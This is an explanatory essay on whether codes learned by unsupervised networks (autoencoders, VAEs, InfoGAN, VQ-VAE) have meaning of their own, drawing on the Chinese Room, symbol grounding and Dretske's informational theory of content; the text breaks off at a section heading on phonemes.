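# Do the symbols that machine-learning systems learn have meaning of their own?

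## The question and the terms it needs

A trained machine-learning system converts an image, a sound or a sentence into an internal state, usually a list of numbers, called a code. In unsupervised learning, engineers train the system on data without labels that identify each example, so nobody decides in advance what the parts of the code will stand for. Some of these codes still correspond to things that people recognise.

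Handwritten digits are the standard small example. MIT's *Representation Learning (Autoencoders)*, a chapter of teaching notes, maps pictures of digits after a network has compressed each one into two numbers. Each picture becomes a point on the map, and pictures of the same digit lie close together. The network was trained on the pictures without being given labels or the number of different digits. A person can circle one crowded region of the map, check a few of the pictures in it and label it "seven".

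The meaning of the written word plainly belongs to the person, but it is harder to say whether the region has a meaning of its own. It may already have been about sevens, in some sense, before anybody looked, or it may have been only a patch of a diagram that a reader found convenient to name. Most of the terms for arguing about this come from philosophy.

### Original and derived meaning

Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. The term has no special connection with intending to do things. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, point out that a belief can be about icebergs and an idea can be about the number 7, but neither an iceberg nor the number 7 is about anything. The *content* of a state is what, if anything, it is about.

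Two states can apply to the same things and still differ in content. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, borrows an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The animals that have hearts are the same ones that have kidneys, but calling a sheep a creature with a heart says something different from calling it a creature with kidneys. The same problem arises for codes. Every picture in the region marked "seven" may be a seven and may also show a flat stroke meeting a slanting one, so a list of those pictures does not settle whether the region is about sevens or about strokes that meet that way.

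Intentional states can also be about things that do not exist, as when children believe in Santa Claus. This makes *misrepresentation*, a state's being wrong about its object, possible. An unusual cause is not enough for misrepresentation. Smoke usually comes from fire, for example, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine is not mistaken about fire.

Some things seem to borrow their aboutness. The ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" concern Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate. A map or a fuel gauge depends on its makers and readers in much the same way. This is derived meaning. Original meaning, in Speaks's definition, is meaning that one cannot explain by pointing to some other thing that already has it, and the usual candidates are thoughts. (Dennett denies that even thoughts have it, and *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) answers him.)

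Dennett and Haugeland give the example of a drinks machine built in the United States to accept quarters. When a quarter drops in, the mechanism enters a certain state, Q. Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and people call those cases mistakes. The machine is then moved to Panama, where its owners want quarter-balboas. Those from 1966 to 1984 came from the same stock as American quarters, and such machines cannot tell the two apart. Q is now correct when the coin is a quarter-balboa and a mistake when it is an American quarter, though nothing inside the machine has changed. What Q means, and when it is wrong, depends entirely on what the owners want. If the region on the digit map is about sevens only because somebody wrote "seven" there, then its meaning, like Q's, comes from people and not from the system.

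### The Chinese Room

The American philosopher John Searle thought that every computer program is in that position. He was criticizing programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program could answer "no", although the story does not say so, because it stored general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

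In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. The second comes with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first by shape alone, and the third comes with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script (the background information), the second a story, the third questions, the rules a program, and the characters he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those equally well.

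To an observer, Searle's answers about the Chinese stories look as good as his answers about the English ones, but he understands only the English. Yet he has everything that a computer running the program would have. He argues that if running the program were enough for understanding, he would understand the Chinese stories too, so it is not enough. He concludes that a program has syntax (rules about shapes) but no semantics (meaning), and that any meaning its symbols appear to have is in the minds of the people who write the program and read the results. He accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as machines. He holds that understanding depends on causal powers like the brain's, much as photosynthesis depends on chemistry, and that only experiments can show whether other materials could have those powers.

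Searle says that his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, and it seems to apply to the digit map too. The network's work is arithmetic, so a clerk could do it on paper, multiplying and adding the pixel values to get the two numbers for a seven without knowing that the values came from a picture.

Searle considers several replies, and two matter most here. The systems reply says that the man is only part of a larger system, which includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender may respond that a subsystem within the man understands it. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers,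 while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that if suitable input and output with a program between them were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand too.

It is doubtful that nothing inside the man understands just because the man himself doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports a counterexample from Jack Copeland: modules in our brains solve the equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though the person catching it may be unable to solve any of them. Haugeland similarly objects that the man only carries out the program, so his failure to understand is not evidence about any mind the program might produce. These objections show that the room does not prove that understanding is absent, but they give no reason to think it is present. Searle can therefore still object that the systems reply assumes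 what it should argue for.

The robot reply, from Yale, gives the computer a body with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle points out that this already concedes his main point, since it adds something beyond the handling of symbols. He then changes the experiment so that some of the characters he receives come from a camera and some that he returns drive the robot's legs. He knows neither fact and goes on matching shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that one kind of causal connection, through a man with a rulebook, fails to supply meaning, not that every kind does. Of the two replies, the robot reply bears more directly on learned codes, because such codes have a causal connection to pictures or sounds that the symbols in Schank's program lacked.

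### Symbol grounding

Ten years later Stevan Harnad, a psychologist then at Princeton, took up that connection in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990). He defines a symbol system strictly, as a set of arbitrary tokens that explicit rules combine and recombine by shape alone, and to which people can systematically assign meanings. He then imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. This is very hard for a person who already speaks another language, though code-breakers manage something like it by drawing on their own language and experience. It is hopeless for someone learning a first language, because each entry leads only to more characters. In Harnad's view, adding the whole of Chinese literature would not help. The symbol grounding problem is how the meaning of a symbol could rest on anything except other symbols.

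His remedy starts with the senses. An *iconic representation* is an internal analogue of the pattern that an object casts on a sense organ. A system can compare two of these icons to tell whether two horses look different, and by how much. But icons blend into one another, so comparing them isn't enough to separate horses from mules. For that the system needs a *categorical representation*, an icon reduced to the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with. Names attach to these categories and can then be combined. Someone who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

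It is tempting to read the digit map as a categorical representation and call the matter closed, but Harnad's text does not allow it. He proposes that a neural network learn the relevant features from feedback that gives the names, which amounts to labels, and the digit network had none. He also denies that categorical representations mean anything by themselves. An icon no more means a horse than the image in a camera does, and a set of category detectors is what he calls an "inert taxonomy" until names enter into combinations that can state something. The digit map has a tie to pictures and no means of combination. (Harnad keeps the word "symbol" for members of a full symbol system. In the cases below it has a weaker sense: any discrete, reusable element of a code, whatever it does or does not mean.)

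Harnad treats the Chinese Room as an instance of his own problem, but he and Searle ask different questions. Searle asks whether running a program could ever be enough for intentionality, and answers no. Harnad proposes a design for what must be added to a symbol to make it about, say, horses. *Referential grounding* is whatever connection makes a symbol about something in this way. If a robot could pick out horses through its own camera, describe them and respond to descriptions, Harnad would count its word "horse" as grounded, while Searle would say the robot has no intentional states. Harnad also admits that his tests cannot guarantee what he calls subjective meaning, so one could solve his problem without solving Searle's. He thought neural networks were exempt from the grounding problem because they are not symbol systems, but the "vector grounding problem", which belongs with the board-game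 model, is a version that applies to them.

### How an autoencoder makes its code

The network behind the digit map is an *autoencoder*, and it has two halves. The encoder takes the pixel values of a picture, several hundred numbers, and returns a much shorter list, the code. The decoder takes the code and returns a full set of pixel values. Training compares the rebuilt picture with the original, pixel by pixel, squares the differences and adds them up:

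error = (x₁ − x̃₁)² + (x₂ − x̃₂)² + … + (x_d − x̃_d)²

Here x₁ is the first pixel of the original, x̃₁ is the same pixel in the rebuilt version, and d is the number of pixels. If two pixels of 0.9 and 0.1 come back as 0.7 and 0.2, they contribute squared differences of 0.04 and 0.01. A procedure called gradient descent then repeatedly makes small adjustments to the internal weights of both halves to lower this reconstruction error over the collection. This requires no labels because each rebuilt picture is compared with its original.

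If the code were as long as the picture, both halves could copy their input, and the error would be zero with nothing learned. Engineers prevent this with a *bottleneck*, a narrow layer in the middle that limits how much information the code can carry. When two numbers have to represent hundreds, nearly all the detail is lost, and training favors keeping whatever reduces the error most. Pixels in pictures of digits do not vary independently, because ink runs along strokes and strokes make up a few common shapes. A code that records the common shape, or the slant, therefore lets the decoder fill in many pixels at once. A stray speck affects only one pixel, so the code omits it and uses the space for information that reduces the error more. When both halves are linear, the solution is principal components analysis, a classical statistical method that keeps the directions in which the data vary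 most.

Squared pixel error is only a rough guide to the differences readers care about. A four and a nine may differ by one short stroke across the top, which covers a handful of pixels, while writing the same digit with a thicker pen changes far more. MIT suggests that an autoencoder might find a compact description made up of the digit, its rotation and the thickness of its strokes, but warns that this is not guaranteed. People collected the pictures, set the width of the bottleneck and chose the measure of error, but they did not label which pictures were sevens.

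### Probes and interventions

Researchers often test what information a code contains by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a particular property from the code. They freeze the autoencoder, run labelled pictures through the encoder and train the probe to predict each label from the code alone. Then they test the probe on new pictures. If it identifies the digit well above chance, the code contains information about which digit the picture shows.

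*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, separates four questions that researchers tend to conflate: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. The retina's output carries information about which object a person is looking at, but in a tangled form that needs much more processing. A sufficiently powerful probe could do that processing itself, and its success would then depend as much on the probe as on the retina's output. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, usually linear ones. Even a simple probe's success doesn't show that the system uses the information, because a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form and still play no part in what the system does.

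Many things carry information about other things. A person's heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight. Baker and colleagues also point out that correlation doesn't account for how a representation can be wrong. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the scene will reach left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. Yet their visual states depend on the scene as reliably as anyone else's, so a probe could still read the object's true position from those states.

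An *intervention* tests whether a system uses its code. The researcher changes only the code, by hand, and observes whether the output changes to match. With an autoencoder, the researcher can raise or lower one number in the code and look at the picture the decoder produces. Some change is expected, because the code is the decoder's only input. The more informative test is whether moving a code from the region marked "seven" to the region marked "one" produces a clear one with the same slant and thickness, or a smear. A hand-made code may also be unlike any that a real picture would produce, in which case the output is weak evidence about how the system normally works.

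Some philosophers would want more than a successful intervention before calling a state a representation. In a neuroscience paper summarised in Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that the same results can often be explained by calling the state a causal mediator, a link in the chain between input and output. They think it matters how later stages of the computation use the state. The point applies to machines as much as to brains, and it is the reason for adding two further tests to those that probes and interventions supply.

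### The four tests

1. Does the code carry the information? A probe can answer this, and so can a plain count of which inputs produce which codes.
2. Does changing the code change the output to match?
3. Was the code selected for that job? The answer is yes if the code is there, in the form it has, because carrying this information helped the system to succeed in training, in evolution or in use.
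4. Can the code be wrong? There must be possible cases in which the state occurs without its object and this counts as an error.

Some of the theories of content that Speaks lists tie content to causes. Fred Dretske, for example, explained a state's content by what the state varies with while it is being learned. Ruth Millikan's theory ties content to biological function. On her theory, a state is about whatever it has the function of occurring with. A function sets a standard, so a state that occurs at the wrong moment has failed to meet it, whether or not an observer notices.

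The drinks machine passes all four tests. State Q carries information about quarters and makes the machine accept the coin, the makers selected the mechanism for that purpose, and it sometimes errs. Dennett and Haugeland still offer it as a textbook case of derived meaning, because both the purpose and the standard of error belong to the owners. So the last two tests count in favour of original meaning only so far as the selection and the standard do not come from a reader. This is hard to judge for learned codes, because training does the selecting but engineers choose what training rewards, and one can dispute whether the resulting job is the machine's or theirs. In the case of the digit autoencoder, training also rewarded only the rebuilding of pixels. If a seven lands among the ones and comes back as a one, that is an error because the pixels do not match, but the pixel standard alone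 does not decide whether it is also an error about *sevens*.

### Four claims to keep apart

The claim that a state has content is about one part of a system. It does not establish three larger claims that people often infer from it: that the system understands, that it is conscious (there is something it is like to be it), and that it has moral status (its interests count for their own sake). A fuel gauge, for example, has derived content, but nobody supposes that it understands petrol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one might hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a robot could have a dog's level of consciousness and understand no language. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey, also treats meaning, representation and consciousness as separate topics. Moral status also requires an ethical premise, such as that suffering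 matters, which experiments on a code cannot establish.

The eight cases that follow concern only the first claim, though not everyone would agree that it can be considered separately. Searle's later writings link meaning to consciousness, and the philosopher Terry Horgan holds that original intentionality requires states with a felt character of their own. If that is right, probing and altering a code could not show that it has original meaning, and the first claim could not be settled without an answer about consciousness. The causal and functional theories do not require consciousness, so under those theories the tests can produce evidence for or against the claim.

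## Image codes learned without labels

The autoencoder behind the digit map may leave empty stretches between the crowded regions, and nothing in its training makes one number stand for slant and another for thickness. Two later designs, the variational autoencoder and InfoGAN, add a term to the training objective that makes the code more orderly. Their individual variables sometimes match properties a person can name on sight, so one can ask what a single variable is about, as well as what a region of the map is about.

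### The variational autoencoder

In a plain autoencoder each picture gets one point as its code. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, gave it a small cloud of points instead. For each code variable their encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which describe a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The code z is a random draw from it, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. The decoder takes this draw and returns a probability distribution over pictures. Training raises the following quantity, averaged over the pictures x:

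L = E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

The term E[log p(x | z)] is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original picture, over draws from that picture's cloud. It serves as the reconstruction error with the sign reversed, so it is larger when the decoder rebuilds the picture more accurately.

The KL term is a penalty. Here q(z | x) is the cloud and p(z) is the *prior*, a fixed distribution that the clouds should stay close to. Kingma and Welling used a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every variable and no correlation between variables. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the cloud departs from the prior and is zero only when the two are the same. For each variable it comes to

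½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has no penalty, but it also gives the decoder no information about the picture. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39), or about 0.82. A variable therefore departs from the prior only where this improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty. Neighbouring clouds overlap, so the decoder has to return similar pictures for similar codes. The penalty also pulls all the clouds towards the same centre, which leaves few gaps between them. A popular variant, the β-VAE, multiplies the penalty by an adjustable constant.

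### InfoGAN

InfoGAN works in the opposite direction and starts from the code. It builds on the *generative adversarial network*, which consists of a generator G that turns random noise z into pictures and a discriminator D that estimates how likely a picture is to be real. Their shared objective is

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first part of V is high when D gives real pictures x a high probability of being real, and the second is high when D gives generated pictures a low one. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it, until the generated pictures are hard to tell from real ones. This objective doesn't constrain how G uses its noise z, so one number in z may affect many properties of the picture at once.

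Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, divided the generator's input into plain noise z and a short code c. They then rewarded the generator for making pictures from which one can recover c. The quantity they wanted to raise is the mutual information between code and picture:

I(c; G(z, c)) = H(c) − H(c | G(z, c))

H(c) is the uncertainty about the code before anyone sees the picture, and H(c | G(z, c)) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For ten equally likely categories, H(c) is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30. The mutual information then ranges from 0, when the pictures contain no information about the category, to 2.30, when the category can always be identified from the picture.

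Computing this exactly is hard, so Chen and colleagues trained a further network, Q, to estimate the code from the generated picture. The average log-probability that Q gives to the true code, plus H(c), is a lower bound on the mutual information, which they call L_I. If Q always gave the true category a probability of one half, for instance, L_I would be 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. The complete objective, which training lowers with respect to G and Q and raises with respect to D, is

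V(D, G) − λ L_I(G, Q)

where λ sets the weight of the information term.

For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one variable with ten categories, c₁, and two continuous variables, c₂ and c₃, between −1 and 1. During training, L_I quickly rose to about 2.30, its maximum for c₁. They then varied one variable at a time while holding the others and the noise fixed. Changing c₁ usually switched the digit. Raising c₂ turned a left-leaning digit into a right-leaning one, and varying c₃ changed the digit's width. The generator also adjusted stroke details so that the results still looked like handwriting. It still produced sensible digits when they extended c₂ and c₃ to −2 and 2, outside the training range. In an ordinary adversarial network without the information term, varying c₁ had no clear meaning.

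Since Q takes a picture and returns a category, it can also sort real digits. Chen and colleagues matched each category to a digit and got an error rate of 5%. In one row of their generated samples, a seven appears under the category matched to nine.

These results satisfy the first two of the four tests, because the code carries information about the digit and changing the code changes the picture to match. The selection test is harder to satisfy. Training selected c₁ for being recoverable from the picture, and any ten kinds of picture that Q can tell apart would give the same value of 2.30. Ten bands of slant, each holding a tenth of the pictures, would in principle do as well. The code probably came to match digits because they differ sharply while slants vary continuously, and because Chen and colleagues chose ten categories with the ten digits in mind. No one labelled the pictures, but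 the choice of ten categories drew on what people already know about digits.

### Comparing separately trained networks

There would be little reason to treat such codes as being about anything if they only reflected the accidents of one training run. Dolgikh (2021) examined this in *Topology of Conceptual Representations in Unsupervised Generative Models*, using a small autoencoder with about 40,000 adjustable weights. It compressed 64-by-64 greyscale pictures of circles, triangles and plain backgrounds into three numbers. Circles, triangles and backgrounds each occupied a connected region of the code space. When Dolgikh averaged the codes of a set of circles and decoded the average, he got a circle. Codes near the border between two regions produced mixed shapes.

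Dolgikh writes that several networks trained on the same pictures showed the same pattern, and concludes that the pattern depends largely on the data rather than the individual network. But he gives no measure of how closely the networks agreed, and the pictures showed only three kinds of simple shape, which is an easy case. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) provides stronger evidence. Its experiments used a few shared reference pictures to match the codes of autoencoders with different starting weights almost perfectly.

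Agreement about regions does not extend to single variables. When Dolgikh moved along one axis of the code, the property that changed depended on where he started. The same axis could change size in one place and contrast or the type of shape in another.

### Why the data do not fix what a variable stands for

Researchers call a code *disentangled* when each variable corresponds to one property that varies between pictures, such as slant. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee such a code.

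A small example shows why. Suppose a code has two independent standard Gaussian variables, z₁ for slant and z₂ for thickness, and turn the whole code by 45 degrees:

w₁ = 0.71 z₁ − 0.71 z₂
w₂ = 0.71 z₁ + 0.71 z₂

Rotating every code by 45 degrees turns (1, 0), the code for a digit with some slant and average thickness, into (0.71, 0.71). With an extra first step that rotates every code back, the decoder recovers the original codes and draws exactly the same pictures as before.

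The statistics of the codes do not change either. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the centre, and (0.71, 0.71) is as far from it as (1, 0), since 0.71² + 0.71² is about 1. Each new variable has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so w₁ and w₂ are independent standard Gaussians. But raising w₁ by 1 while holding w₂ fixed increases the slant by 0.71 and reduces the thickness by 0.71. Each variable mixes the two factors, and no number of unlabelled pictures can show which of the two codes is right.

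Locatello and colleagues proved that any code with two or more independent continuous variables, Gaussian or not, can be remapped in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the distribution of codes, and so of pictures, stays the same. A method can still disentangle the variables in practice if its built-in preferences, which they call inductive biases, happen to suit the data.

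The researchers trained more than 12,000 models to test how well existing preferences work. They combined six variants of the variational autoencoder with six strengths of the extra penalty, fifty random seeds (which set the starting weights) and seven collections of pictures whose true factors were known. On average, the choice of variant explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Neither the reconstruction error nor the other label-free measures tracked the scores reliably, so one could not pick out the good runs without labels. A researcher who shows a picture grid in which one variable neatly controls slant may therefore have used knowledge of slant to choose the network.

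The rotation doesn't change the information in the code as a whole. A linear probe could recover slant from the rotated code as 0.71 w₁ + 0.71 w₂, as accurately as before. The theorem is therefore compatible with saying that a code contains slant, but the data alone can't justify saying that its first variable *stands for* slant.

### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

The variational autoencoder already has one such support, which qualifies the example. Its encoder can represent only clouds that line up with the axes, because it returns a separate σ for each variable and no correlation between them. Suppose the cloud for some picture has standard deviations of 0.1 in slant and 0.5 in thickness. After the 45-degree turn, the cloud is tilted, with a covariance of ½ (0.01 − 0.25) = −0.12 between w₁ and w₂, which the encoder cannot represent. The turned code would score worse on the full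 training objective, even though it fits the distribution of pictures equally well. If the two standard deviations were equal, the cloud would be round and the turn would not change the score.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, argue that this overlooked restriction explains much of the success of variational autoencoders. They replaced the axis-aligned cloud of a β-VAE with a more flexible one and left the rest of the model unchanged. Averaged over ten seeds, one standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on pictures of three-dimensional scenes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on flat shapes, though the scores behind the 0.53 average varied widely between runs.

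Their theory turns the restriction into an explicit assumption. Make a tiny change in slant and write down how much each pixel changes, then do the same for thickness. Multiply the two lists pixel by pixel and add up the products. Simon and colleagues require the total to be zero for every pair of factors at every point, which means that the factors push the picture in perpendicular directions:

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j

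where f is the function from factors to pictures. With some further technical conditions, they prove that the factors are unique, apart from their order and the scale on which each is measured, if the factors are also independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. The 45-degree example has two Gaussian factors, so this result doesn't rescue it.

They also prove uniqueness for factors that depend on one another, if each factor has a limited range and every combination of values within those ranges can occur. They illustrate this with a ball on a field. One can describe its position by its distances along the two sides, or by its direction and distance from the centre, and both descriptions satisfy the perpendicularity condition. On a rectangular field, every pair of side distances is possible, but the longest distances from the centre occur only towards the corners, so only the side distances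 meet the assumption that every combination can occur.

In a test with 720 models on artificial data, networks with the perpendicularity constraint often recovered the factors almost perfectly, while networks without it fitted the data but failed to find the factors. Simon and colleagues had generated the data to satisfy the assumptions, and real digits may well not satisfy them. Slanting a stroke and thickening it both change the pixels along its edges, and the products of these changes may not add up to the zero that perpendicularity requires.

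Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, also define factors by how they act on the picture, and do not require them to be statistically independent. In the simplest case, each factor controls its own set of pixels, as when two objects sit side by side without touching. They also cover factors whose pixels overlap, as with shadows or partly hidden objects. Neither factor's pixels can then lie entirely within the other's, and the code must meet further conditions on how many pixels its variables affect. Earlier researchers had used other information, such as the order of frames in a video, several views of one scene, or deliberate changes to it.

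These theorems establish what a variable stands for only under certain conditions. Simon and colleagues call perpendicular influence a defining property of a meaningful concept, and a code that meets their conditions does find the factors defined that way. But people's own concepts of slant and thickness may not have that property. If they don't, the factors the code finds are still unique, but they don't match those concepts.

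### Information and the disjunction problem

The codes so far have passed tests of information, so the theory of content that fits them best is one that starts from information. Fred Dretske set it out in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). A signal r carries the information that something, s, has a property F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal has to make certain what was uncertain without it.

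This standard is hard to meet. A variational autoencoder adds Gaussian noise to its codes, and a Gaussian's density is never zero, so any picture could in principle have produced any code. A sampled code therefore never makes it strictly certain that the picture shows a seven. Using the mean μ as the code, as researchers usually do, avoids this problem because the mean has no added noise.

On Dretske's definition, the turned code has definite content. If w₁ is 0.71, the slant might be 1 with thickness 0, or 0 with thickness −1, but slant minus thickness must be 1. The variable carries that information whether or not anyone has a word for it. The informational theory therefore allows a machine's code to have content that no reader put there. But it assigns far too much content, because every variable in every possible turning of the code carries information about some mixture of features.

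This definition has trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose that, of every 100 pictures in the category matched to "seven", 95 show a 7 and 5 show a strongly slanted 1. The probability of a 7, given the category, is 0.95, so the category does not carry the information that the picture shows a 7. The probability of "a 7 or a slanted 1" is 1, so by the definition the category carries that information instead. The slanted 1s then count as part of the content rather than as errors. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the word "or" in the description, and Jerry Fodor pressed it against theories of this kind. Because anything that produces a state can be included in what the state is about, a theory that relies on reliable correlation leaves no room for misrepresentation, the subject of the fourth test.

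Dretske answered that a state gets its content during a learning period. If only 7s produce the state during training, it means "seven", and it is a mistake when a slanted 1 later produces it. Fodor objected that there is no principled way to say when learning ends, and that a slanted 1 would also have produced the state during training if the learner had been shown one.

The objection about the end of learning loses its force for a neural network, because engineers stop training at a definite moment and freeze the weights. The other objection becomes stronger, because the training collection included images of slanted ones, and nobody corrected the network when it grouped them with the sevens. In Dretske's account, correction narrows a symbol's content. Unsupervised training leaves correction out, so his theory favours "seven or slanted one" as the content of such a code.

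### Defining a representation by what can be recovered

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, propose to start from the other end. They define what an internal state represents by what one can recover from it, whatever caused it. In their notation, h is the state, s is a signal such as a digit or a whole picture, and π is a readout, a procedure that takes a state and returns a signal:

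h represents s if and only if s = π(h)

A second function gives the true signal for each input. A state misrepresents its input when the readout returns a different signal. The system must also get at least two different signals right, which excludes a readout that always gives the same answer. The paper's example is a person who sees a rope and reports a snake. The rope caused the brain state, but the report is the readout, so the state misrepresents the rope as a snake. Likewise, if the readout of an InfoGAN category is "seven" and the true signal is "one", putting the slanted one in that category is an error after all.

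On this definition, many different states can represent the same input, and Onoo and colleagues tried to find out how many. They recorded the activity that 64 photographs caused in image-recognition networks and added noise to it. They then searched for the picture whose activity came closest to the noisy version. In the lower and middle layers of one network, VGG19, the recovered picture correlated with the original at above 0.9 even when the correlation between the noisy and original activity had dropped to 0.3. One photograph thus corresponds to a broad region of possible states. However, like a powerful probe, the search performs computation that the network itself never does, so later layers may not use the information it recovers.

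The definition allows for error only once someone has chosen the readout and the true signal. A researcher could read the same category out as "seven or slanted one" and set the true signal to match, and the 5 errors in every 100 would again count as correct. The disjunction problem now applies to the choice of readout instead of the state, so the category is much like the drinks machine, whose owners decided which coin counted as a mistake.

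The decoder is the one readout of an autoencoder's codes that no outsider has to choose. If we use it, a code represents the picture that the decoder produces from it, and misrepresents to the extent that this picture differs from the original. Nearly every code would then be slightly wrong, so we would have to allow some tolerance. The decoder also returns only pixels, so we can't tell from it, any more than from the pixel error, whether a slanted 1 that comes back as a 7 is an error about digits.

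## Speech compressed into a few hundred units

It was hard to say what a single variable in the image codes stands for, because a continuous code can be rotated without losing information. A code chosen from a fixed list avoids this problem, since renumbering the entries renames them without mixing them. Training still has to determine which inputs share an entry, and a person still has to work out what those inputs have in common. Speech is a natural place to try this, because people already write it down with a few dozen letters.

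### The nearest vector in a codebook

The best-known design of this kind is the *vector-quantised variational autoencoder*, or VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Between the encoder and the decoder it has a codebook, a list of K vectors, e₁ to e_K, that the network learns during training. The encoder turns a short stretch of the input x into a vector z_e(x). The network then looks for the nearest codebook vector:

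k = the j for which ‖z_e(x) − e_j‖ is smallest

The decoder receives e_k in place of z_e(x). It can look e_k up in the codebook, so the encoder needs to send only the index k.

Suppose the codebook has three vectors, e₁ = (0, 1), e₂ = (1, 0) and e₃ = (−1, 0), and the encoder returns (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are

to e₁: 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45
to e₂: 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05
to e₃: 1.9² + 0.2² = 3.65

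The code is therefore 2, and the decoder gets (1, 0). If the encoder had returned (0.8, 0.3), the code would also have been 2, so the decoder could not have distinguished the two inputs. With 512 entries, each code carries at most 9 bits.

Training lowers a loss with three parts:

L = −log p(x | e) + ‖sg[z_e(x)] − e‖² + β ‖z_e(x) − sg[e]‖²

Here e is the chosen vector, and sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the bracketed term as fixed. The first part is the reconstruction error. (The original paper omits the minus sign, which is needed for a loss that training lowers.) The second part moves the chosen codebook vector towards the encoder's output. In the example, a step covering a fifth of the distance would take e₂ from (1, 0) to (0.98, 0.04). The third part keeps the encoder's output close to the chosen vector. Van den Oord and colleagues set its weight β to 0.25 and found that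 values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference. The variational autoencoder's KL penalty drops out because, with all K entries equally likely in advance, it is log K whichever entry is chosen.

Choosing the nearest vector is a problem for gradient descent. A tiny change in the encoder's output usually leaves the choice, and therefore the reconstruction error, the same, so gradient descent has no basis for adjusting the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues solve this by calculating how the decoder's input should change to lower the error, then applying the same change to the encoder's output, as if the lookup were not there. This can move the output closer to a different entry, which the lookup will then select next time.

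### The same codes in another voice

The first speech experiment used recordings of 109 speakers and a codebook of 512 entries. The encoder halves the length of the signal six times, so the code sequence is 64 times shorter than the waveform. The decoder receives the codes and a label identifying the speaker.

The rebuilt recordings contain the same words as the originals, but the waveforms look quite different and the prosody, the rhythm and melody of the voice, has changed. When Van den Oord and colleagues gave the decoder one speaker's codes with another speaker's label, it produced the same words in the second speaker's voice. They conclude that the codes have the same "meaning" across voices.

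This experiment changes the speaker label and keeps the codes fixed, so it is mainly evidence about what the codes leave out. They leave out the voice partly because the decoder already gets it from the label, so any of a code's 9 bits used for the voice would be redundant. The system was given labels for the speakers, though not for the speech sounds.

The separation may be less clean without that label. HuBERT is a network that learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden stretches of speech. Researchers often then sort its internal vectors into clusters to make discrete units. In *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, Yeh and Tang (2024) found plenty of information about the speaker in these units, and phonetic information in the remainder that the clustering throws away.

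Whether a code can alter the melody of speech without changing the words also depends on the language. In Mandarin, as *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (2024) explains, "ma" can mean "mother", "hemp", "horse" or "scold", depending on its tone. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) compared several ways of making discrete units for Mandarin and Yorùbá. The continuous vectors preserved tone well, but turning them into units always damaged tone more than consonants and vowels. *ToneUnit* (2024) reports tone shifts when a system synthesises Mandarin from such units, which could in principle change one word into another. Reconstruction error does not distinguish a loss of pitch that changes a Mandarin word from one that does no harm to an English sentence.

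### Matching codes to phonemes

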